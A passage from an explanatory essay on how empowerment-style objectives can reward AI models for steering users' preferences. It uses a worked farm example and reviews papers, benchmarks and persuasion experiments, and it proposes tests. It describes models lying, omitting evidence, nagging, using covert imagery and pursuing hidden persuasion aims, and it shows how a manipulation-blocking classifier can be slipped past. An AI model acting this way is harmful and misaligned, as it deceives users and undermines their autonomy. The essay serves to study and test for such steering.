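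The trouble with baselines is part of a more general problem: what should an assistant maximise when its own actions can change what the person wants? Carroll and colleagues address this question in the 2024 paper that describes Alice and Bob. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions over time with states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. Their version adds the person's cognitive state, written θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the assistant's actions can change θ as well as the rest of the world.

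In this model, an assistant influences someone if θ develops differently than it would have if the assistant had done nothing. An objective gives an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it has this effect. The designer must then choose which of the person's possible evaluations should count, and the paper compares eight ways to choose.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
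|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Rewards any influence that ends in approval |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The one the person would have had without the assistant | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still reward influence |
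| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if preferences develop as they would have without the assistant | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Limits what the assistant can do, and can still reward influence such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One that the designers consider correct | Requires designers to know which one is correct |
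| Unambiguous desirability | Every one the person could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

Every objective in the comparison either led to undesirable influence in some example or was impractically cautious. An assistant can change a person's preferences even when its objective ignores their later preferences. In the paper's example, Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life if he had it. An assistant that maximises Derek's initial reward urges him into poetry and keeps him there, which makes him hate what it is doing for him.

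The paper's own proposal is unambiguous desirability, under which a policy passes only if it scores at least as highly as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. For Mara, negotiating a clause that let her leave the farm later would probably pass, since it helps her whichever future she prefers. Candid advice that led her to give up the farm would fail, because it would be worse than doing nothing by the preferences of a Mara who still wanted the farm.

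These objectives score satisfaction, so the comparison does not directly show that a capacity-based objective must fail in the same way. An unmodified capacity score does not distinguish good changes of preference from bad ones. Designers who repair it by penalising some changes have to make that distinction, and they face the same choice between permitting bad influence and preventing good influence. The paper's examples are small and constructed, so they prove that each failure is possible but not how common it would be. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people usually manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wants are changing.

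### Penalising false beliefs

Designers could instead focus on what people believe about one another's behaviour, which helps shape their preferences. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the gap between these beliefs and the predictions of the assistant's own model.

This would deter the lie to Mara and Jonas, which gained about 1.5 bits by convincing each of them that the other would press their parents for money. Suppose each is 90 per cent sure of this, while the assistant knows that both will hold back. A common measure of the gap between their beliefs and the assistant's is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra surprise, in bits, that someone can expect from having the wrong probabilities. Here it is log₂ (1/0.1) ≈ 3.32 bits for each sibling, or 6.64 in total. If the designers give the gap a weight above about 0.22, the penalty exceeds the gain from the lie.

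A constraint that covers only beliefs about people's behaviour would not rule out the lie about the farm's accounts. Kanwal and Tran propose a broader constraint, under which the expected error in any factual belief that shapes someone's preferences must not grow. This would rule out the lie, but not a picture Mara doesn't notice, a true but slanted figure or a month of nagging, all of which could leave her factual beliefs as accurate as before.

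Sound arguments presented selectively are harder to classify. If the assistant never mentions the survey of people who took over family farms, Mara's guess about its result may not change. Her error hasn't grown, so the constraint permits the omission. A penalty on the gap between her guess and the result gives the assistant some reason to tell her. Suppose 80 per cent of the people surveyed were glad of their choice, and Mara guesses 50 per cent. The gap is about 0.28 bits, while leaving out the survey gained the assistant 0.27 bits over candid advice. At a penalty weight of 1, the assistant would barely prefer to mention the survey, and at a weight of one half it would leave it out.

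Heitzig and Potham's version also measures accuracy against the assistant's model. Mara grew up with Jonas and may predict him better than the assistant does. If so, the assistant can reduce its penalty by talking her out of a correct belief. Heitzig and Potham want the penalty to encourage the assistant to share its model of human behaviour with people, but it could also lead the assistant to tell Mara things that Jonas had told it in confidence.

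### Weighting the goals that a person seems to have

Goal-based power counts every listed goal equally, including goals that Mara would never adopt. Heitzig and Potham mention that an assistant could start out ignorant of people's goals, gradually learn about them, and weight each goal by how likely the person is to hold it. Designers could adjust how quickly the assistant learns and forgets to strike a balance between only empowering people and only serving their apparent wants.

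This would make the help more relevant, but it also restores the incentive to change what people want. Suppose that Mara could attain an easy goal with probability 0.9 and a hard one with probability 0.4. The assistant gives a weight of 0.8 to the hard goal, which she seems to want, and 0.2 to the easy one. With ζ = 2, her power is

log₂ (0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.9²) = log₂ 0.29 ≈ −1.79 bits

If the assistant persuades her to want the easy goal instead, and the weights swap, her power becomes

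log₂ (0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.9²) = log₂ 0.68 ≈ −0.56 bits

The score rises by 1.23 bits although she is no more able to attain either goal. To raise the score as much by helping her with her original goal, the assistant would have to double her chance of attaining it, from 0.4 to about 0.8.

Slower learning reduces the incentive without removing it. If the assistant's estimate moves only a quarter of the way after the conversation, the hard goal's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.65. The gain is still 0.42 bits, and it grows as the estimate catches up. Freezing the weights at the start would remove the gain, but the assistant would then keep serving Mara's old goals even if she changed her mind for good reasons.

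The weights can also give the assistant a reason not to find out what she wants. If it considers the two goals equally likely, her power is log₂ 0.485 ≈ −1.04 bits. If it learned her goal, her power would be either −0.30 or −2.64 bits with equal probability, an average of −1.47. Asking her would therefore lower the expected score by 0.43 bits, unless the answer let the assistant help her enough to offset the loss.

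This repair penalises none of the six influences, and any of them raises the value of the assistant's objective if it moves Mara towards a goal she could attain more easily.

### Counting states of mind among the outcomes

Kanwal and Tran argue that when an assistant can affect what people believe and want, its designers cannot judge empowerment "solely over external states". They want an assistant that is unsure of someone's preferences to preserve that person's ability to revise them. They do not give a formula, but a designer could extend Klyubin's formula by including Mara's later preferences in the outcome.

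For example, she could spend a week on the farm or at a vet's practice, and the outcome would be the life she wanted afterwards. The capacity would be 0 bits if someone had indoctrinated her so thoroughly that she would want the farm either way, and higher if her experiences could change her mind. The score therefore penalises an assistant that leaves her unable to reconsider, even if the farm and all four careers remain available.

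It also rewards making Mara's preferences easier to change. Suppose she is fairly settled and would want the farm with probability 0.9 after a week there and 0.7 after a week at the practice. Her capacity to change her own preferences is then about 0.05 bits. If the assistant made her so impressionable that the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, her capacity would rise to 0.53 bits. An assistant that offered to make her want anything she named would raise it further.

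This objective at least distinguishes between the things that might change Mara's preferences. If she adopted whatever the assistant had last told her, her own choice of how to spend the week would make no difference, and the score would be 0. The assistant therefore has a reason not to make her preferences depend on its messages alone. But it has no reason to prefer that the week at the practice teach her something about the work rather than merely change her mood, because the formula counts any reliable effect.

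The score also doesn't reflect how a person came to her present values. Mele's brainwashed academic, Beth, would score the same as Ann if the brainwashing left her as able as Ann to change her mind in future, a result Mele would reject. Of the six influences, the score detects only those that make Mara less able to reconsider, so it would detect pressure that leaves her afraid to think about the subject but not one faint picture of a distant city.

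Kanwal and Tran combine empowerment with the limits on influence and factual error described above, and with two further constraints. Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. Reflective endorsement requires that, at the end of the period, the person is not too dissatisfied with how things went. This constraint has the same weakness as the final-reward objective, since an assistant could satisfy it by shaping the preferences its user will judge it by. *Constructive Alignment* describes its formalism as a sketch, leaves the baseline, measures and tolerances open, and reports no experiments.

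### Restricting the means of influence

Designers could also keep the score unchanged but restrict how the assistant may maximise it. For example, a rule against lying would exclude the false police story told to Jonas, however high its score.

Such a rule needs a definition of the permitted means, and philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) draws a useful distinction between meta-preferences, which are about which preferences to have, such as a wish to be free of a prejudice, and preference-change preferences, which are about how one's preferences form. Mara might be content to end up wanting a career and still object to an assistant that nagged her into wanting one.

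Franklin and colleagues collect several standards for acceptable influence, which would give different verdicts on Mara's assistant:

- Ben Colburn objects to unconscious influence because people cannot correctly understand why they have the preferences it produces. This rules out the unnoticed pictures but not open nagging.
- Cass Sunstein calls influence manipulative if it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice. The selected sound arguments might pass, since Mara reflects on each of them.
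- Richard Thaler accepts influence that makes it easier for people to do what is good for them, and rejects influence that works against their interests. The pictures might pass if waiting was good for her.
- Thaler and Sunstein's libertarian paternalism guides people towards their own goals without changing those goals. Even candid advice might fail if it led Mara to stop wanting the farm for its own sake.

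The paper also discusses the 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act, which prohibited subliminal techniques that distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. That wording would have allowed pictures that did Mara no harm.

Designers could ask each user which changes to their preferences they would welcome, instead of choosing one standard for everybody. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) criticises the path-specific objective, the penalty on preference shifts and Everitt and colleagues' redesigned click score because none of them considers whether the user welcomes the change. Some people like what a recommender does to their tastes, and the paper argues that only their meta-preferences can separate welcome shifts from manipulative ones. Mara could tell her assistant at the start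 that it may argue with her as hard as it can, as long as it doesn't hide evidence or bring up the subject again once she has asked it to stop.

An assistant could influence these preferences too. If it updates the rules as Mara talks, it might persuade her to relax them, and if it never updates them, she cannot correct a rule she regrets. It must also judge how much weight to give her meta-preferences. Franklin and colleagues caution that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Mara may sometimes wish she cared less about her parents' approval, but that does not justify the assistant in changing how much she cares.

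A rule against changing people's values also does harm if it is too strict. *The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of essays by Ammann, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. On this view, legitimacy depends on how the change came about, so a legitimate change need not be an improvement. One possible test is how far the person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

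Candid advice passes that test easily. Nagging fails, because Mara asked the assistant to stop and it carried on. The pictures and the survey also fail, because she couldn't redirect the effect of pictures she never noticed or allow for a survey she didn't know existed. But the test is hard to apply to people who deliberately give up the power to stop, such as someone who enters a clinic for an addiction and asks the staff to ignore later requests to leave. The result is also unclear for a recommender that gradually leads someone to spend their evenings on a new interest, since the person never quite decided to take it up, though they could drop it at any time.

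Even an agreed definition of manipulation would need a reliable way of applying it. Suppose the designers train a classifier to block manipulative messages and it catches 99 per cent of them. If the assistant can choose among 1,000 messages to Mara and 500 are manipulative, about five will get through. An assistant that picks the highest-scoring message left will send one of those five whenever it scores higher than every honest alternative. The assistant would have less reason to favour manipulative messages if the designers also gave it no credit for effects it achieves by changing her preferences, so the rule and the path-specific objective are likely to work better together than separately.

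## How to test an assistant for steering that leaves options open

After designers repair a capacity-based objective, or decide that it needs no repair, they still have to test whether the trained assistant steers people. Calculations like those about Mara show what an assistant would gain by steering someone, but not what it does in conversation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation by AI along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Testers need separate evidence for each axis.

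### Evidence on the four axes

A tester can draw a causal influence diagram of the training process to look for an incentive to influence people. The diagram needs to cover the whole process, not just the objective, because an assistant that learns by imitating human text may pick up manipulative habits that no reward encouraged. An assistant with an incentive to influence people may still not act on it, because it may have had too little training or data to learn how.

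Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to mean that a system behaves as though it plans how its actions will affect some objective, whether or not it has a mind. A tester can check for this by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the assistant adapts to keep its influence. Suppose it usually talks people out of farming with figures on farm closures. The tester could pair it with people who ignore figures. If it switches to frightening stories about debt, and then to flattery when those fail, it is probably selecting whatever works. An honest adviser might also try a second explanation, so the tester should check whether the assistant stops once the person understands the facts and still disagrees.

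Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. One way to test for it is to ask people to predict what the assistant will recommend to somebody else. Those who can't predict that it nearly always favours the more flexible option have probably not understood its influence on them. This may be better than asking them directly about that influence, because people may be wrong about how a system works and the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

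To show that an assistant's influence harms people, a tester has to compare how they fare with how they would have fared without it. Random assignment makes this comparison possible for a group, though not for any one person, and the tester doesn't need to model how preferences would have drifted on their own.

### Measures that miss steering

Counting options detects an assistant that lets Mara's deadline pass, but it detects none of the six influences, because they leave the contract and the four careers open to her.

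An assistant's measured success depends on when the tester records the user's aim. In the earlier example of the veterinary and bookkeeping courses, if the tester counted how many people got what they applied for, the assistant that changed Mara's mind would score 90 per cent and the other 30 per cent. Recording her aim before the first conversation corrects this, but the tester would then also count her as a failure if candid advice gave her a good reason to change it.

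Acceptance rates also don't show whether people already wanted what an assistant suggested or were talked into it. Suppose two assistants each make one suggestion to 100 people, and 60 people accept in both cases. All 60 who accepted the first assistant's suggestion already wanted it, but the second assistant talked 30 of its 60 into accepting. Only a record of earlier preferences or a control group would reveal the difference.

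### What benchmarks and field data show

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether assistants support human agency in six ways, including Avoid Value Manipulation. Each test in that category is a single message from a simulated user who holds an unusual value and faces a decision where acting on it means giving up a conventional benefit. For example, the user might care about palindromes and stand to lose money by acting on that. A second language model deducts points if the assistant steers the user towards the conventional benefit.

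Across 25 models and 500 such messages, the average score was 42.1 per cent. Meta's models averaged 56.2 per cent and Anthropic's 25.1 per cent, although Anthropic's did best across all six behaviours combined. The judging model agreed moderately well with the average of several human raters, and better than individual raters agreed with one another.

A low score is hard to interpret, however, because an assistant that respects the user's value but points out how much money is at stake may lose points for what Mara would call candid advice. The benchmark also records only what the assistant writes in one reply, so it cannot show whether anyone's preferences changed. Sturgeon and colleagues describe it as a diagnostic tool and warn developers against treating the score as a target.

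*Who's in Charge?* examines real conversations instead. Its definition of disempowerment suits this question because it covers people whose beliefs become distorted, whose value judgements stop being their own, or whose actions no longer fit their values, even if they keep all their capacities. A language model rated 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of them, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000.

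About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development. Mara's conversations about her parents and the farm are more like the first group. The most common way of distorting beliefs was to validate what the user already thought, and fabrication was rare. A tester who only checks for false statements by the assistant would therefore miss much of the distortion.

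The study also found signs that distortion had actually happened, to beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and to actions in 0.018 per cent. It found no signs of distorted value judgements, but this is weak evidence of safety. The method only detects a change if the user shows signs of it in the same conversation, for example by expressing regret, and someone whose values an assistant has changed may not regret it. There was also no control group, so the study cannot show what the same people would have thought without the assistant.

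### Experiments with people

The closest existing model for a test of steering is a study of online shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book from a large catalogue. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so about 20 per cent of people should choose one if nothing influences them. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading language models.

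| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in keeping the book after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
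| The same, with the persuasion concealed | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. For the last column, the researchers offered to swap the book for one dollar, both before and after revealing which books were sponsored.

Everyone could still choose from the same catalogue, so this is steering that leaves options open. Because sponsorship was random, the effect can't be explained by the sponsored books being better. Labels and a warning did not significantly reduce the effect, so people may be steered even by a method they have been told about. Telling the model to conceal its aim made it less persuasive but harder to detect, which suggests that an assistant has to give up some influence to hide it.

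*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view of a policy, an investment or a food supplement from 0 to 100, discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of cards, and then rated it again. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. Mara's assistant might work in a similar way, by choosing which sound arguments to present.

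In the policy discussions, 30.3 per cent of the model's messages contained a manipulative tactic under the first instruction and 8.8 per cent under the second. Both versions changed people's views more than the cards did, and their effects did not differ significantly. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes of view. Counting manipulative phrases in a transcript is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the effect on the person, because an assistant could use few such phrases and still steer people just as far.

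The model was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, where the version told not to deceive strengthened people's existing views less often than the cards did. The cards were one-sided, so the comparison shows how much conversation adds to the effect of one-sided written material. A test for steering also needs a comparison with neutral material.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller trial, in which 233 people considered hypothetical problems with one good option and three harmful ones. They rated the options before and after talking to a neutral assistant, one with a hidden aim, or one with a hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics. In emotional problems, 12.8 per cent of decisions moved to a harmful option with the neutral assistant, 42.3 per cent with the hidden aim alone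 and 41.5 per cent with the added tactics. In financial problems, about 60 per cent moved with either manipulative assistant. For the neutral assistant, the paper inconsistently gives 28.3 per cent in the results and 35.8 per cent in the abstract.

A control group matters because more than a quarter of financial decisions got worse even with the neutral assistant, which had no hidden aim. Satisfaction was a much weaker sign of manipulation. Between 76 and 87 per cent of participants found the manipulative assistants helpful, compared with 87 to 98 per cent for the neutral one.

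In all three experiments, the researchers told a model to steer people or gave it a hidden aim. The experiments show that current models can steer people, but not that a training objective leads them to do so. No published study appears to have tested whether an assistant trained on an empowerment objective steers people. The user study by Ellis and colleagues did not measure steering, and Heitzig and Potham leave tests with human participants to later work.

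### A test for an empowerment-trained assistant

An assistant that maximises the running total of capacity should be biased towards whichever choice leaves the user more options afterwards. A test should therefore offer a choice in which one option, chosen at random, is more flexible. For example, researchers could offer each participant a free place on a pottery course or a photography course, and toss a coin to decide which of the two the participant may later exchange for any of four others. If participants generally shift towards the exchangeable course, a liking for pottery cannot explain it.

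The procedure has seven steps:

1. Before any conversation, participants rate both courses from 0 to 100 and say which they would take. They also say which methods of persuasion they would object to.
2. The researchers fix the places, prices and deadlines so that the assistant cannot alter them. At the end they check that participants know both courses are still available.
3. They assign people at random to an assistant trained on the empowerment objective, to the same model without that training, or to a neutral written description.
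4. Participants make a real choice. The researchers compare how many in each group take the exchangeable course, and how many individuals switched from their first answer.
5. A month later, before the courses begin, participants rate both again and may change their choice.
6. The researchers then disclose the assistant's objective, show people the messages that influenced them, and add any relevant facts the assistant left out. Participants may change their choice once more.
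7. Finally, participants say whether they endorse their choice and, separately, whether they endorse how the assistant affected it.

Both assistants may move people towards flexibility, because the exchange right is a good reason to prefer a course and any competent adviser might mention it. Only the extra movement under the first assistant can be attributed to its training, so the comparison between the two matters most. Stating a preference at the start may also make people stick to it, which would hide some steering. The researchers can estimate this effect by not asking a random part of each group for an initial preference.

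The number of participants depends on the smallest shift worth detecting. For two groups of equal size in which proportions p₁ and p₂ choose the exchangeable course, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, counting shifts in either direction. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real shift of the stated size, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. For a move from 50 to 60 per cent,

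n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 385

Three groups would then need 1,155 people. If a fifth of them did not return after a month, the researchers would have to recruit about 482 per group to have 385 left.

Smaller effects take many more people to detect. Detecting a shift from 50 to 55 per cent takes about 1,560 people per group, while about 22 per group would be enough for an effect as large as the one Salvi and colleagues found between search and persuasion. A side effect of training is likely to be weaker than the result of a direct instruction to persuade, so a small study that finds no effect would be weak evidence that there is none. Even a five-point shift could matter for an assistant with millions of users.

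A shift shows that the assistant influenced people's choices, but candid advice can do that too. To tell manipulation from candid advice, the researchers need to examine the messages and know what the assistant left out. They could give it ten checked facts about the courses, five favouring each choice, and record which ones it passes on. An assistant that regularly mentions all five facts for the exchangeable course and only one against it is selecting facts that favour that course, even if every sentence is true.

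The follow-up after a month helps to narrow down what caused a preference. A preference that disappears within days probably came from pressure or a passing mood. One that lasts could come from understanding or from an uncorrected false belief, and the disclosure in step 6 helps to tell which.

The test has to use low-stakes decisions, because researchers cannot ethically manipulate someone into giving up a farm. This limits what it can show about larger decisions. People may be easy to steer on an evening course because they give it little thought, but they may also be easier to steer than expected on a decision about their whole future, because they are tired and worried.

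### Whether endorsement settles the matter

Asking people whether they endorse a change has the same weakness as Kanwal and Tran's reflective endorsement, because the assistant may also have changed what people approve of. Its appeal is that it seems to respect people's authority over their own lives.

*Who's in Charge?* compared users' ratings of real-world conversations that showed signs of actual distortion. Ratings were well below average when users had apparently acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, partly because the signs included expressions of regret. Ratings were above average when users had adopted false beliefs. Approval therefore seems least reliable when people don't know that anything has gone wrong.

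Disclosure helps with this, but less than one might hope. In the book experiment, about 35 people in 100 kept their book, and about 5 of those 35 gave it up after learning how the model had persuaded them. The others may have approved of the persuasion, or they may have valued the book at more than a dollar. So the test needs separate questions about the choice and the method.

A more demanding check is to steer people in both directions. Researchers could randomly assign participants to an assistant that recommends the exchangeable course or to one that recommends the fixed course. If 80 per cent of the people persuaded by each assistant later endorsed the change, they would be endorsing whatever the assistant had recommended. An 80 per cent rate for an empowerment-trained assistant would then be no evidence that it had led people towards what they really valued. If 80 per cent endorsed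 one change and 30 per cent the other, endorsement would be more informative.

Researchers can also use the answers from step 1, which the assistant could not have influenced. If Mara said beforehand that she objected to one-sided advice, her later approval of it deserves less weight, although she may have changed her mind for good reasons. People who never talked to the assistant could also judge the transcripts. The assistant hasn't influenced their values, but those values may differ from Mara's.

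### A simulation with a persuasion action

Designers can run a cheaper test in simulation before recruiting anyone. The published simulations described earlier did not test persuasion, because they either fixed the person's behaviour or gave the assistant no way to talk. Designers could add a single persuasion action that changes how likely the simulated person is to choose each option, then compare objectives directly.

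Mara's two-step decision is enough for a first version of the test. The assistant can either say nothing or persuade her, which lowers her chance of signing from 0.7 to 0.1. Both actions leave every option open. The table shows the predicted gain from persuading her under each objective, in bits of that objective's own score, based on the figures from earlier sections.

| Objective | Gain from persuading her (bits) |
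|---|---|
| One capacity for both steps | 0 |
| Running total of capacity | 1.08 |
| Running total, with no credit for effects through preferences | 0 |
| Running total, minus 2 bits per unit of change in her chance of signing | −0.12 |
| Effective empowerment, if the four careers attract her equally | 0.67 |
| Effective empowerment, if she would certainly become a vet | −0.41 |
| Goal-based power, 2025 version, if the model treats this as a new goal | 0 |

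Designers can measure these incentives by penalising the assistant for persuading and raising the penalty until it stops. An assistant trained on the running total should keep persuading until the penalty reaches 1.08 bits. Where the predicted gain is zero, any penalty should stop the assistant from persuading, and any bonus, such as a slightly better user rating, should make it start. With neither a penalty nor a bonus, the two actions score equally, so the assistant may persuade in half of the runs by chance. Without the penalty test, a tester could mistake that result for evidence of an incentive to persuade.

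The simulation should also let the assistant choose how strongly to persuade. Under effective empowerment, talking a would-be vet down to a 0.1 chance of signing the contract loses 0.41 bits, but making her evenly undecided gains 0.12 bits. A simulation with only one strength of persuasion would miss that. It also needs an action that removes the contract, because the running total without credit for preferences passes the persuasion test but still rewards obstruction.

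The exact gains can be calculated with arithmetic, but the simulation is worth running because real training uses approximations. An assistant trained on a rough substitute for empowerment, like the one Du and colleagues used, may find that persuasion earns rewards it wouldn't earn under the exact formula.

The simulation cannot show how often real people would give in, because its designers decide how persuadable the simulated person is. Using a language model to play the person makes the conversation more realistic, but the results can still mislead. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often in synthetic dialogues than with real participants, probably because the simulated people behaved differently.
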